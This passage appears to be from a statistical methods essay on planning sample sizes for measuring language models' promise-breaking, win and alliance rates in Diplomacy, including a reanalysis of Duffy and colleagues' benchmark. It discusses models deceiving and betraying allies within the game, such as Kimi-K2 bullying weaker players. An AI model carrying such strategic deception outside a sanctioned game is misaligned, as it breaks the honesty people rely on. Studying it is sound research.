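| One 40% rate, to within ±5 points | 28 | 46 | 119 |

The first row is roughly the gap between the lowest and highest betrayal rates that Duffy and colleagues reported. The correction adds one game to each of the first three rows. The last row uses the t distribution directly, which adds two or three games.

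Misjudging ρ can change the number of games needed about as much as halving the difference to be detected. A researcher who assumes ρ = 0.05 and plans 28 games per model to detect a 10-point difference would need more than four times as many if the true value is 0.3. Halving the difference to 5 points while ρ stays at 0.1 takes a little under four times as many games (182 instead of 47).

Published correlations for language models vary widely, and some fall outside the range of 0.05 to 0.3. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports correlations within a scenario from near zero to 0.31, depending on the metric and the model. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models the same 99 programming problems five times each and found correlations within a problem of 0.59 to 0.95. Such high values make sense for programming, where a model tends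 to pass a given problem every time or fail it every time. They seem unlikely for Diplomacy, because the promises in a game differ from each other much more than five attempts at one problem do. Still, the correlation could exceed 0.3, and at ρ = 0.6 detecting the 10-point gap would take 235 games per model.

A pilot helps to estimate the correlation, but only roughly. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the correlation in the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because most of the error came from which problems were in the sample. An error of 0.1 may matter little when the true correlation is 0.74, their median. But if a Diplomacy study assumed a correlation of 0.1, the true value could be 0.2, and the study would then need about 85 games instead of 47.

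More games are also needed when the number of promises varies widely between games. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding 25% more clusters (here, games) to protect against this, which raises the 47 games to about 59. It also gives four clusters per group as the bare minimum. A randomization test, which measures how often shuffling the games between the two models would produce a gap as large as the observed one, shows why. Six games can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so with three games per model the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. That is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, even if one model broke every promise and the other broke none. With four games per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.03.

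Random mistakes by the judge that marks promises as kept or broken only slightly increase the number of games needed. If the judge mislabels one promise in ten at random, rates of 40% and 50% are measured as 42% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The real differences between games, which are the main source of noise, shrink by the same factor, so the requirement rises only from 47 games to about 51 (own calculation, at ρ = 0.1). A judge that makes more mistakes about one model than about the other is a much worse problem, because it biases the comparison and playing more games doesn't remove that bias.

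The table also assumes that the two models play in separate games, so a comparison that needs 47 games per model takes 94 games in total. Seating both models in every game takes fewer. If their betrayal rates within a game have a correlation of 0.2, the guess used in the previous section, an analysis of the difference in each game needs about 39 games in total. One 42-game schedule would therefore be enough to detect a 10-point gap between two models chosen in advance. If the correlation is zero, the same schedule has about 75% statistical power. The drawback, as described earlier, is that models in the same game influence each other's behavior.

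### Win rates

A seat either wins its game or doesn't, so each game provides only one observation per model. m is therefore 1, and the design effect disappears.

Suppose an average model wins 1/7 of its games and a strong one wins 2/7. The variances are 6/49 and 10/49, and the squared gap is 1/49, so the formula gives 7.85 × 16, or 126 games per model, even for an advantage this large.

If one of the two rates is already known, the study has to estimate only the other:

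n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 1/7 and p₁ = 2/7, this gives 56 games. The 1/7 baseline is exact in one useful design, where the tested model plays against six copies of a single reference model. If the two models are equally strong, the tested model should win 1/7 of games on average, provided it plays every country equally often and every game has a winner.

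Diplomacy games often end without a single winner. Fewer than half of Burton's full-press games between humans had one. If 40% of games have a single winner, an average player wins 5.7% of the time and a player twice as likely to win does so 11.4% of the time.

| True win rates | Games per model, both rates unknown | Games, lower rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 against 2/7 | 126 | 56 |
| 1/7 against 1/5 | 679 | 321 |
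| 5.7% against 11.4% | 373 | 160 |

Draws therefore triple the number of games needed to detect the same relative advantage (own calculation). Before starting, a study of win rates should choose a turn limit and a rule for naming a winner at that limit, because a rule that leaves most games undecided loses most of the evidence.

Two models can also share games here. If one wins 2/7 and the other 1/7, the variance of the difference in a shared game is 3/7 − 1/49 = 20/49, so the comparison takes 7.85 × 20 = 157 games. With separate sets, each model would need 126 games, for a total of 252. Sharing takes more than 126 because the two models can't both win the same game, which increases the variance of the difference.

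### Alliance rates

A claim that two named models tend to ally has the same problem as a claim about wins, because each game adds only one observation of the pair. If the two models meet the definition of alliance in 8 of 20 games, the rate is 40% and the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.24/20), or about ±21 points. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, runs from 22% to 61%. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points takes 93 games. Distinguishing a 40% rate from a 20% rate takes 79 games per pair if the pairs play in separate games, and distinguishing 40% from 50% takes 385 per pair.

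For a claim about how often Claude allies with Gemini, 20 games provide only 20 observations, one per game. Those games contain 420 pairs in total, 21 in each, but the other 20 pairs in a game, such as Grok and DeepSeek, provide no evidence about whether Claude allies with Gemini.

The 21 pairs are relevant if the claim is about alliances in general, such as how often two copies of the same model ally when copies fill all seven seats. But they aren't 21 independent observations, because they overlap. France belongs to six of them, and a France that is at peace with England has more armies to send against Germany. In the extreme case, the board splits into two blocs and everyone in a bloc counts as allied. Knowing which of the other six countries side with France is then enough to work out all 21 relationships, so the game provides at most six yes-or-no facts.

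With 21 pairs and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3, so a game provides as much information as seven independent pairs. Measuring a general alliance rate of 40% to within ±10 points would take 16 games (own calculation). If the pairs were independent, the formula would give five games.

Treating the pairs as separate findings causes a different mistake, which is to read chance differences as evidence of "natural allies" and "natural enemies" among the models. Suppose seven different models play 20 games, and every pair has the same true alliance rate of 40%. The pair that allies most often will typically do so in about 12 games, or 60%, and the pair that allies least often in about four, or 20% (own calculation, treating the pairs as independent).

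### Comparing many models

Comparing every model's betrayal rate with every other's can also produce false positives. Every's exhibition had 18 models, or 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. If all 18 were identical and a researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, they should expect about eight false positives (153 × 0.05). The chance of at least one would be about 89% (own calculation, assuming the models' estimates are independent and equally precise).

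The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 153 comparisons must then reach p < 0.00033, or 3.59 standard errors instead of 1.96. For 80% power in each comparison, the multiplier in the sample-size formula rises from (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 to (3.59 + 0.84)² = 19.7, so the study needs about 2.5 times as many games.

| Planned comparisons | Threshold for each | Multiplier | Games per model for 40% against 50%, ρ = 0.1 |
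|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 47 |
| 7 | 0.71% | 1.6 | 74 |
| 17 (18 models, each against one reference) | 0.29% | 1.9 | 87 |
| 21 (all pairs of seven models) | 0.24% | 1.9 | 90 |
| 153 (all pairs of 18 models) | 0.033% | 2.5 | 117 |

Playing 117 games with each of 18 models requires 2,106 seats, or at least 301 games if tested models fill all seven seats. The number of games needed rises most steeply between one comparison and several, and slowly after that. Testing all 153 pairs on wins and alliances as well as betrayals would make 459 tests, but would raise the multiplier only from 2.5 to 2.8.

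Some studies of language models in games use a power calculation to choose their sample size. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compared models with humans in a simple strategic game, using seven pairwise tests. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.007 and an expected difference of 0.8 standard deviations, it needed about 36 agents per group and used at least 49. If Diplomacy betrayal rates have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across games, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is about 14 points. A study planned to detect a difference that large would probably miss one of 5 points.

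Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's method also keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and tests the smallest at 5%/153, the next at 5%/152, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The looser Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, to 5%. It reports the differences with the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/153.

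Suppose there are ten comparisons with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008, 0.018, 0.040, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80.

| Method | Differences reported | Why it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 0.15 is above 0.05 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.006 is above 0.05/10 = 0.005 |
| Holm | 3 | 0.008 is above 0.05/7 = 0.0071 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5 | 0.040 is above 6 × 0.05/10 = 0.030 |

Holm's method seems the better choice for a headline such as "Claude betrays more than any other model", where the whole claim could rest on a single false positive. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for a first pass to choose which differences to test with more games. The proof behind the Benjamini-Hochberg method covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons that share models don't clearly meet either condition. Holm's guarantee holds under any dependence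 between the tests.

The correction has to cover every comparison the study made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas illustrates this with nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models has eight gaps between neighbors, but it implies 36 comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant, although each of the three would have passed an ordinary test on its own (own calculation from the published scores). Only total scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models' answers as unrelated, and a question-by-question comparison might have separated these pairs. Even 14,042 questions per model did not settle the order, and no Diplomacy study will have that many games. With 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbors were unresolved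 even at the ordinary 95% level.

Correcting for multiple tests cannot make up for tiny samples. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which tests models on simple video games, had five runs per model in most comparisons. It ran 697 pairwise tests and found no significant difference after controlling the false discovery rate. With five runs each, the most extreme possible result, five wins against none, has a p-value of 0.008. For even that result to survive the correction, at least 111 of the 697 tests would have had to be equally extreme (own calculation). The lack of significant differences is therefore almost no evidence about whether the models differ.

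### Simulating a design that the formula does not fit

Real tournaments break the formula's assumptions because games differ in length, some countries give players more reason to betray than others, and models play in the same games. A researcher can instead simulate the tournament many times and count how often the planned analysis detects the difference. This takes an afternoon of programming and no model calls beyond those in the pilot.

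1. **Run a pilot.** Ten games is a reasonable start. For each promise, record the game, the model, the country, the recipient and whether the model kept it.
2. **Fit a model to the pilot.** Estimate the average betrayal rate, the effect of each country and ρ. Keep the list of how many promises each game contained.
3. **Choose the difference to look for.** It should be the smallest that would matter. The gap observed in the pilot is a poor choice, because ten games can easily exaggerate it.
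4. **Simulate one tournament.** Follow the real schedule of games. For each model in each game, draw an underlying betrayal rate, then a number of promises from the pilot's list, then the number broken.
5. **Analyze the simulated data** with exactly the test planned for the real data, and note whether the result is significant.
6. **Repeat** steps 4 and 5 about 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the statistical power. With 2,000 repetitions, a figure near 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points.
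7. **Change the number of games** and start again from step 4 until the share reaches 80%.

The beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1, is a convenient choice for drawing the underlying rates in step 4. For an average rate p, its two parameters are p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a model that breaks 40% of its promises gets parameters of 3.6 and 5.4, and one that breaks 50% gets 4.5 and 4.5. If the rate drawn for the first model is 0.55 in a game with 62 promises, the program gives each promise an independent 55% chance of being broken. Drawing each model's rate separately treats seats in the same game as independent. To allow for retaliation, the program would need to draw correlated rates.

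If longer games in the pilot have higher betrayal rates, the simulation should preserve that relationship, for example by drawing each game's length first and letting the betrayal rate depend on it. This matters most for the ratio of total broken promises to total promises, because long games have the most influence on it.

Running the whole simulation once with the difference set to zero is a useful check for false positives, also called type I errors. About 5% of the simulated tournaments should then give a significant result. If 9% do, the planned analysis produces too many false positives, and its apparent statistical power is overstated. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* used this check on medical trials, simulating 50,000 datasets for a treatment with no effect to study the excess false positives that arise when there are few clusters.

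The simulation depends on the pilot's estimates, and the ten-game pilot described earlier narrowed ρ only to between 0.04 and 0.30. Running the simulation at both ends of that range shows how much the required number of games could vary. If the simulation gives 25 games at one end and 120 at the other, the pilot was too small to plan from, and the next 20 games should serve mainly to measure ρ.

### Checking results as they arrive

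Testing after every game and stopping once the difference is significant raises the false positive rate above 5%. This is tempting in Diplomacy studies because the games are slow, so researchers see results long before a study ends.

Even if two models are identical, the estimated gap between them moves up or down a little after each game. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. A study that tests repeatedly and stops at the first such gap has many chances to find one. Stopping this way can only add false positives, because a study that looks significant after 14 games ends and reports a difference, while one that doesn't continues and may still cross the threshold at game 30. With no limit on the number of games, it is certain to cross eventually.

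Statisticians have known since the 1960s how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. Testing halfway through and at the end raises it from 5% to about 8%. Five equally spaced tests raise it to 14%, ten to 19% and twenty to 25%. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, show that repeated checks also cause errors in rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

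A team can make a milder version of this mistake without noticing if it plays 23 games per model, gets p = 0.08, and plays another 23 to see whether the effect is real. It would have stopped if the first result had been significant, so it has tested twice. Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a budget fixed in advance, does no harm.

The simplest valid rule is to schedule the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold than p < 0.05 at each one. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's version requires p < 0.016 at every look, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Keeping 80% power raises the maximum number of games by about 23%. For the 10-point gap at ρ = 0.1, this means five batches of 12 games per model. If the true gap is larger than expected, the study will often finish after two or three batches.

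Other methods allow a look after every game and any reason for stopping. One is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with 95% probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it to evaluators who want to stop as soon as an estimate is accurate enough, because an ordinary interval keeps its promise only at a sample size chosen beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula. After n independent results between 0 and 1, the 95% interval extends this far on each side of the average:

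√[ ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Here δₙ is the error allowance for the nth look. The allowances shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them sum to 5%.

If each result is one game's betrayal rate, the interval is ±50 points after 20 games and still ±26 after 100 (own calculation). An ordinary interval after 20 games would be about ±8 points if game rates have a standard deviation of 17 points. The formula gives such wide intervals because it assumes only that rates lie between 0 and 1. It is valid but close to useless for Diplomacy, so a researcher who wants to check the results after every game needs a method that uses how little the rates vary.

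Khosravi and Huo use such a method, based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that model A breaks more promises than model B. The games come in pairs, one for each model. After each pair, the gambler's wealth changes by this factor:

1 + λ × (A's betrayal rate − B's betrayal rate)

λ is the share of wealth at stake, say 0.5. If A breaks 60% of its promises in its game and B breaks 40%, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.1. If A is really no worse than B, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the wealth can't be expected to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the betting continues. A second gambler can bet on the opposite outcome. To keep the total error at 5%, each of them must then reach 40.

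With a true gap of 10 points and the usual variation between games, a gambler who stakes half would typically take about 90 pairs of games to reach 40 (own calculation). One who stakes 0.9 would take about 60. The fixed plan needed 47. Being able to stop at any moment adds some games, but far fewer than the simple formula suggests.

The bets are fair in Diplomacy only if they meet two conditions. First, the two models in a pair must play the same country against the same opponents, or at least draw their countries by lot. Otherwise a gambler could profit from knowing that A is about to play Austria. Second, each bet must cover a whole game, because betting separately on 50 promises from one game would treat dependent results as independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which applies the same idea to models that read financial charts, calculates its evidence from whole episodes and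 warns that shuffling the results does not remove the dependence within an episode.

Khosravi and Huo extend the method to a full ranking. Their version needs a score between 0 and 1 for every model on every item, and the scores can depend on each other in any way. Diplomacy fits this if the same seven models play in every game, with countries drawn by lot and no memory between games. Each game can then serve as one item with seven betrayal rates, however much the players provoked each other. The method assigns a gambler to each of the 42 ordered pairs of models. A Bonferroni rule would declare a difference only once a gambler's wealth reached 42 × 20 = 840, which would take about 160 games for a 10-point gap under the same assumptions, with half the wealth at stake. Khosravi and Huo's rule is never stricter than this, because it discards orderings of the models that the evidence contradicts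 and ignores combinations of results that no ordering allows. A model that makes no promises in a game has no score for that game, so the study would need to decide how to handle such games before it starts.

One of the method's main advantages, dropping a model as soon as its rank is clear, doesn't carry over to Diplomacy. On an ordinary benchmark, this saves money without affecting the remaining models, which still answer the same questions. In Diplomacy, another player has to replace the dropped model. If the most treacherous of the seven models is replaced by a more honest one, the other six models' betrayal rates may change.

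## What eight and twenty games per model established in a published study

Duffy and colleagues released *Democratizing Diplomacy* as a preprint in August 2025 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. The study reports scores from 20 games per model and betrayal rates from eight, in enough detail to compare both with the requirements in the previous section. Twenty games were enough to separate the strong models from the weak ones, but not to rank the strong ones. Eight games were probably too few to establish which model betrays most.

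The study cannot settle the arguments about o3 and Claude, because none of the 12 models in its score table is a Claude model and the study gives betrayal rates for only four models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2, Mistral-Small and Qwen3.

### The design

In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model from Mistral, play the other countries. Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, and games stop at the end of 1925. Duffy and colleagues had written better prompts but used a plainer set here to avoid steering the models' behavior.

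Every model played the same country against the same opponent, which rules out bias from differences in either. Each game produced one score, so there is no design effect. However, the results cover only one country and one fairly weak opponent. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge both limits, along with the 1925 cutoff and the three negotiation rounds.

The score combines survival, size and speed:

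game score = last year alive + supply centers held then + years left until 1925 (winners only)

The years apparently count from 1900, since the average scores lie between 29 and 41. A France that survives to 1925 with 12 centers gets 25 + 12 = 37. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centers gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, and one that loses its last center in 1908 gets 8.

The AAAI version of Duffy and colleagues' paper has the same game counts, p-values and betrayal rates as the preprint. It omits the preprint's appendices, which contained the table of scores, the distribution of betrayal rates and two detailed accounts of games. It also softens some of the wording and adds a link to a dataset of results.

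### Scores from twenty games

The preprint lists each model's average score with a ± figure that it does not define, but the p-value for o3 against Kimi-K2 indicates that the figure is a 95% margin of error. The two models scored 41.2 ± 3.1 and 40.6 ± 3.7, and the paper gives their gap as 0.65 points with p = 0.79. Treating the ± as a 95% margin gives standard errors of 3.1/1.96 = 1.58 and 3.7/1.96 = 1.89. The standard error of the gap is then 2.46, which gives p = 0.79, as reported. If the ± were a standard deviation, p would be about 0.55, and if it were a standard error, about 0.89.

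With that settled, the table also gives the spread between one game and the next, which is the standard error times √20 (own calculation):

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between games | o3's lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 7.1 | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
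| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Command-A | 32.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

The large differences between models are statistically reliable. Each of the top six models outscored each of the bottom five by at least 3.7 standard errors, and all 30 of those gaps remain significant after Holm's correction for the 66 possible pairs (own calculation). This shows that ordinary language models differ in how well they play Diplomacy, at least as France against Devstral-Small.

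The games do not establish the order of models within each group. None of the 15 gaps among the top six is statistically significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 11 gaps between neighbors in the whole ranking, only two are significant before correction, and neither is afterward. o3's first place therefore shows little more than that it belongs to the leading group. The paper says that the confidence intervals overlap and that more trials would help.

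The number of additional games needed depends on the gap between the models. Confirming a lead of 0.65 points with 80% statistical power would take about 2,250 games per model (own calculation), but that lead is worth only two-thirds of a supply center, which is too little to justify running so many games. With 20 games each, the study was likely to detect a difference between o3 and Kimi-K2 only if it was at least about 7 points.

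The weak models need far fewer games because their scores vary less. They mostly survive with a handful of centers, whereas a strong France sometimes wins early and collects a large bonus. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about a dozen games per model if both models vary as little as GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-Small, but more than 100 if they vary as much as o3 and Kimi-K2 (own calculation). This is a problem because the strong models are the ones people want ranked. Duffy and colleagues suggest that a later final year might also separate the models better. It might, but it would also increase the winner's bonus and therefore the variation between games.

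The paper reports a correlation of 0.651 between these scores and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Each model is one independent data point, so the sample size is 12. The 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89 (own calculation), so the correlation could be anything from weak to very strong. Narrowing the interval much would require more models.

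### Whether alliances held o3 back

o3 and Kimi-K2 scored about the same but got on very differently with their neighbors. The other players kept rating o3 favorably even as its army grew, and rated Kimi-K2 much worse. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations might have a cost, because a player with many friends may hesitate to take their territory. To explore this "damping effect", they ran the same benchmark in no-press mode. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points there (p = 0.021), against 0.65 points in full-press (p = 0.79).

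It's tempting to conclude that o3 is better than Kimi-K2 without messages and no better with them. But the hypothesis concerns the change in o3's lead, so the test has to compare the two leads (own calculation):

1. A p-value of 0.021 corresponds to 2.31 standard errors, so the no-press lead has a standard error of 3.1/2.31 = 1.34 points.
2. The full-press lead has a standard error of 2.46 points, from the score table.
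3. The leads differ by 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points, with a standard error of √(1.34² + 2.46²) = 2.80.
4. That is 0.87 standard errors, which gives p = 0.38.

The 95% interval for the effect of removing the messages on o3's lead runs from −3 to +8 points, so removing them might have increased the lead or reduced it.

Much of the contrast between the two p-values comes from the standard error of o3's lead, which is almost twice as large in full-press as in no-press. If o3 had led by the same 3.1 points in full-press as in no-press, the full-press p-value would have been 0.21, so one result would still have been significant and the other not.

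The idea that friendships hold o3 back therefore remains untested. Assuming the no-press runs also had 20 games per model, detecting a change of 2.45 points in o3's lead would take about 205 games per model in each mode, or more than 800 in total (own calculation). Even with that many games, a larger lead without messages wouldn't confirm the idea, because Kimi-K2 might simply have played worse. It plays France by issuing threats, which it can't do without messages. If friendships were holding o3 back, o3's own score should rise when messages are removed, but the paper reports only its lead.

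### Betrayal rates from eight games

Duffy and colleagues measured betrayal by tracking France's promises in eight games per model. The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. They call the analysis preliminary and give no confidence interval or significance test for the 16-point gap.

Eight games per model can support it only if a model's betrayal rate varies little from game to game. A t-test with that many games has 80% statistical power to detect a 16-point gap when the standard deviation across games is about 11 points (own calculation), but only about 40% when it is 17 points, as in the ten-game pilot described earlier.

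A standard deviation of 11 points would be low. If the study counted one promise per turn, a full game to 1925 contains at most 50 promises. Even if those promises were independent, chance would give the per-game rates a standard deviation of about 7 points. For the standard deviation to stay below 11 points, the intraclass correlation could be no higher than about 0.03, well under the values assumed in the previous section.

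The preprint has a figure showing how the game rates were distributed, but doesn't give standard deviations in the caption or text. Kimi-K2's unusually steady rates help a little, because the test depends on the average of the two models' variances. If Kimi-K2's rates had a standard deviation of only 7 points, Gemini-2.5-Flash's could be about 13 and the study would still have adequate power. The comparison may therefore have been well powered, but the figure doesn't establish that.

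An observed gap can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the gap a study of that size could reliably detect. The 16-point gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 is significant if the typical standard deviation across games is below about 15 points. But it is the largest of the six pairwise gaps among the four models, and a Bonferroni correction for all six lowers that limit to about 10 points (own calculation). The gap may well be real, but the paper doesn't report the standard deviation needed to test it. The linked dataset might provide it, if it includes the promise labels for each game.

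The paper also reports no clear relationship between betrayal and model size. With four models, only an extremely strong relationship could have shown up.

### What the two models promised

The breakdown by type of promise is more informative than the totals, because the two models made different promises.

| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash: share of promises | Broken | Kimi-K2: share of promises | Broken |
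|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 14.7% | 18.9% | 13.3% | 49.3% |
| Neutrality | 41.8% | 10.4% | 30.4% | 29.9% |
| Joint attack | 25.2% | 59.8% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Support | 18.3% | 65.8% | 8.4% | 71.8% |

Multiplying each share by its betrayal rate and adding the results gives 51.2% for Kimi-K2, which matches the reported average, and 34.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, one point below the reported 35.2%. Presumably the reported figure is an average of each game's betrayal rate, and games with more promises had lower rates.

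Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were for joint attacks, and both models broke about 60% of those. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and kept its own rate for each type, it would have broken 39.8% of them. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix, it would have broken 48.4%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for 3 to 6 of the 17 percentage points between the two models' rates of broken promises (own calculation).

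Most of the rest comes from promises of defense and neutrality. Kimi-K2 broke its defense promises, which include non-aggression pacts, two and a half times as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by betrayal than the total is, and it seems the most interesting lead in the data. But at 50 promises per game, the comparison would rest on fewer than 60 defense promises per model, all from the same eight games.

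All four models usually broke promises of support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand strategic cost and break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but mistakes in writing orders could also explain the result. The harness's instructions for writing orders list the ways a model's units can support each other, but not the ways they can support another country's units, which the model has to work out from the map. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid. The judge counts a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help but got the order wrong would be recorded as breaking its promise.

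The judge is also instructed to count conditional promises, such as an offer to help if the other side withdraws first. When it later decides whether France kept its word, it is given the promises and the subsequent actions, but it has no instructions for cases where the other side never met the condition. Playing more games would measure all these rates more precisely, but it wouldn't separate deliberate betrayal from mistakes. Comparing each broken promise with the private summary the model wrote before submitting its orders would help more with that.

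### How reliable the labels are

Duffy and colleagues checked the labeling by running three copies of GPT-4o at different temperatures on 50 messages. The copies agreed on 84% of labels, with a Cohen's κ of 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose that each copy mislabels a share e of promises, independently of the others and equally often in both directions. Two copies disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

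2e(1 − e) = 0.16

This gives e = 0.088, close to the one in ten assumed in the previous section. The measured gap between two models is 1 − 2e = 0.82 times the true gap, so a measured gap of 16 points would correspond to a true gap of about 19.

Detecting an 18% smaller gap takes about 50% more independent promises (1/0.82² ≈ 1.49). A study that records one yes-or-no event per game would therefore need about 50% more games. For betrayal rates, the number of games rises by only about 8%, as in the previous section's example.

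With only 50 messages, the agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%, which puts the error rate between 4% and 17%. More importantly, copies of one model tend to misread the same message in the same way, and agreement between them can't reveal mistakes they share, so the 9% is probably closer to a minimum. Li and colleagues used a stronger check for their own automated labels of negotiation tactics, comparing them with labels that three human experts gave to 128 messages.

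The two agreement figures are also a little odd together. With 84% agreement, κ is 0.5 only if about 80% of the labels are of one type. Kept and broken promises in this study split much more evenly, which would give a κ of about 0.68 (own calculation). The check may have mainly covered whether a message contained a promise, not whether France kept it. If so, nobody has tested the judgment on which the betrayal rates depend.

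### A large effect from a change of prompt

The clearest result from a small number of games is the effect of more aggressive prompts. Early on, the models ordered their units to hold far too often, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of prompts. The last included lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompts and 9 of 10 with the most aggressive ones.

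Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.02 for this difference. It holds the total at 12 wins in 20 games and calculates how often a random split into two groups of ten would be at least this lopsided. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten games out of 20. In 1,760 of them the first group has three wins, and in 66 it has two, the fewest possible. Together these make up 0.99% of the splits, and counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles that to 2.0%.

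Ten games per prompt were enough to detect the improvement because it was so large, at 60 percentage points. Even so, its 95% interval runs from about 17 to 81 points, and if the true win rates were 30% and 90%, a study of this size would miss the difference a third of the time (own calculation). Detecting a more ordinary improvement, from 30% to 50%, would take about 91 games per prompt. The 60 points may overstate the improvement somewhat, because the winning prompt was the last of three attempts. The steady fall in hold orders makes it unlikely that the whole effect is luck.

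The score table comes from games played with the plain prompts. Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded especially well to better instructions, so the bottom half of the table might move much closer to the top with the aggressive prompts. Playing more games with the plain prompts would not show whether this happens.

### Kimi-K2 in two games

The preprint describes two of Kimi-K2's games in detail. In one, mentioned earlier, Kimi-K2 played France and invaded a compliant Italy, played by Devstral-Small.

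In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In Fall 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centers, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and then attacked Ankara, and by Fall 1905 Turkey had no centers left. Kimi-K2 then agreed to disband its last fleet and, as a parting gift, told o3 what Italy and Austria were planning.

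Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones, so it must be assessing its opponents in some way, though they say the mechanism is unclear. The two games show that Kimi-K2 can behave in both ways, but not why, because almost everything differs between them. Kimi-K2 was a dominant France in 1906 in one game and a Turkey under attack in 1903 in the other. A player that always bullies from a strong position and gives way from a weak one would behave the same way in both games without knowing anything about its opponents.

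The benchmark games can't show whether Kimi-K2 plays differently against o3, because every opponent in them is Devstral-Small. A direct test would have Kimi-K2 play Turkey many times, with either o3 or Devstral-Small as Russia and the same models in the other five seats. If Kimi-K2 gave up a home center in 60% of games against o3 and 20% against Devstral-Small, about 20 games with each opponent would be enough to detect the difference (own calculation).

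The AAAI version omits both games but keeps the claim. It says Kimi-K2 becomes "restrained" against stronger models, instead of "markedly restrained" as in the preprint, and no longer calls the supposed opponent modeling "sophisticated". The discussion still says some models "dramatically adapt" to stronger opponents.

### Game counts in other Diplomacy research

Twenty games per model is not unusually small for this field. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result in full-press Diplomacy, which comes from 40 games. Meta's agent Cicero played anonymously in an online league, where it faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents.

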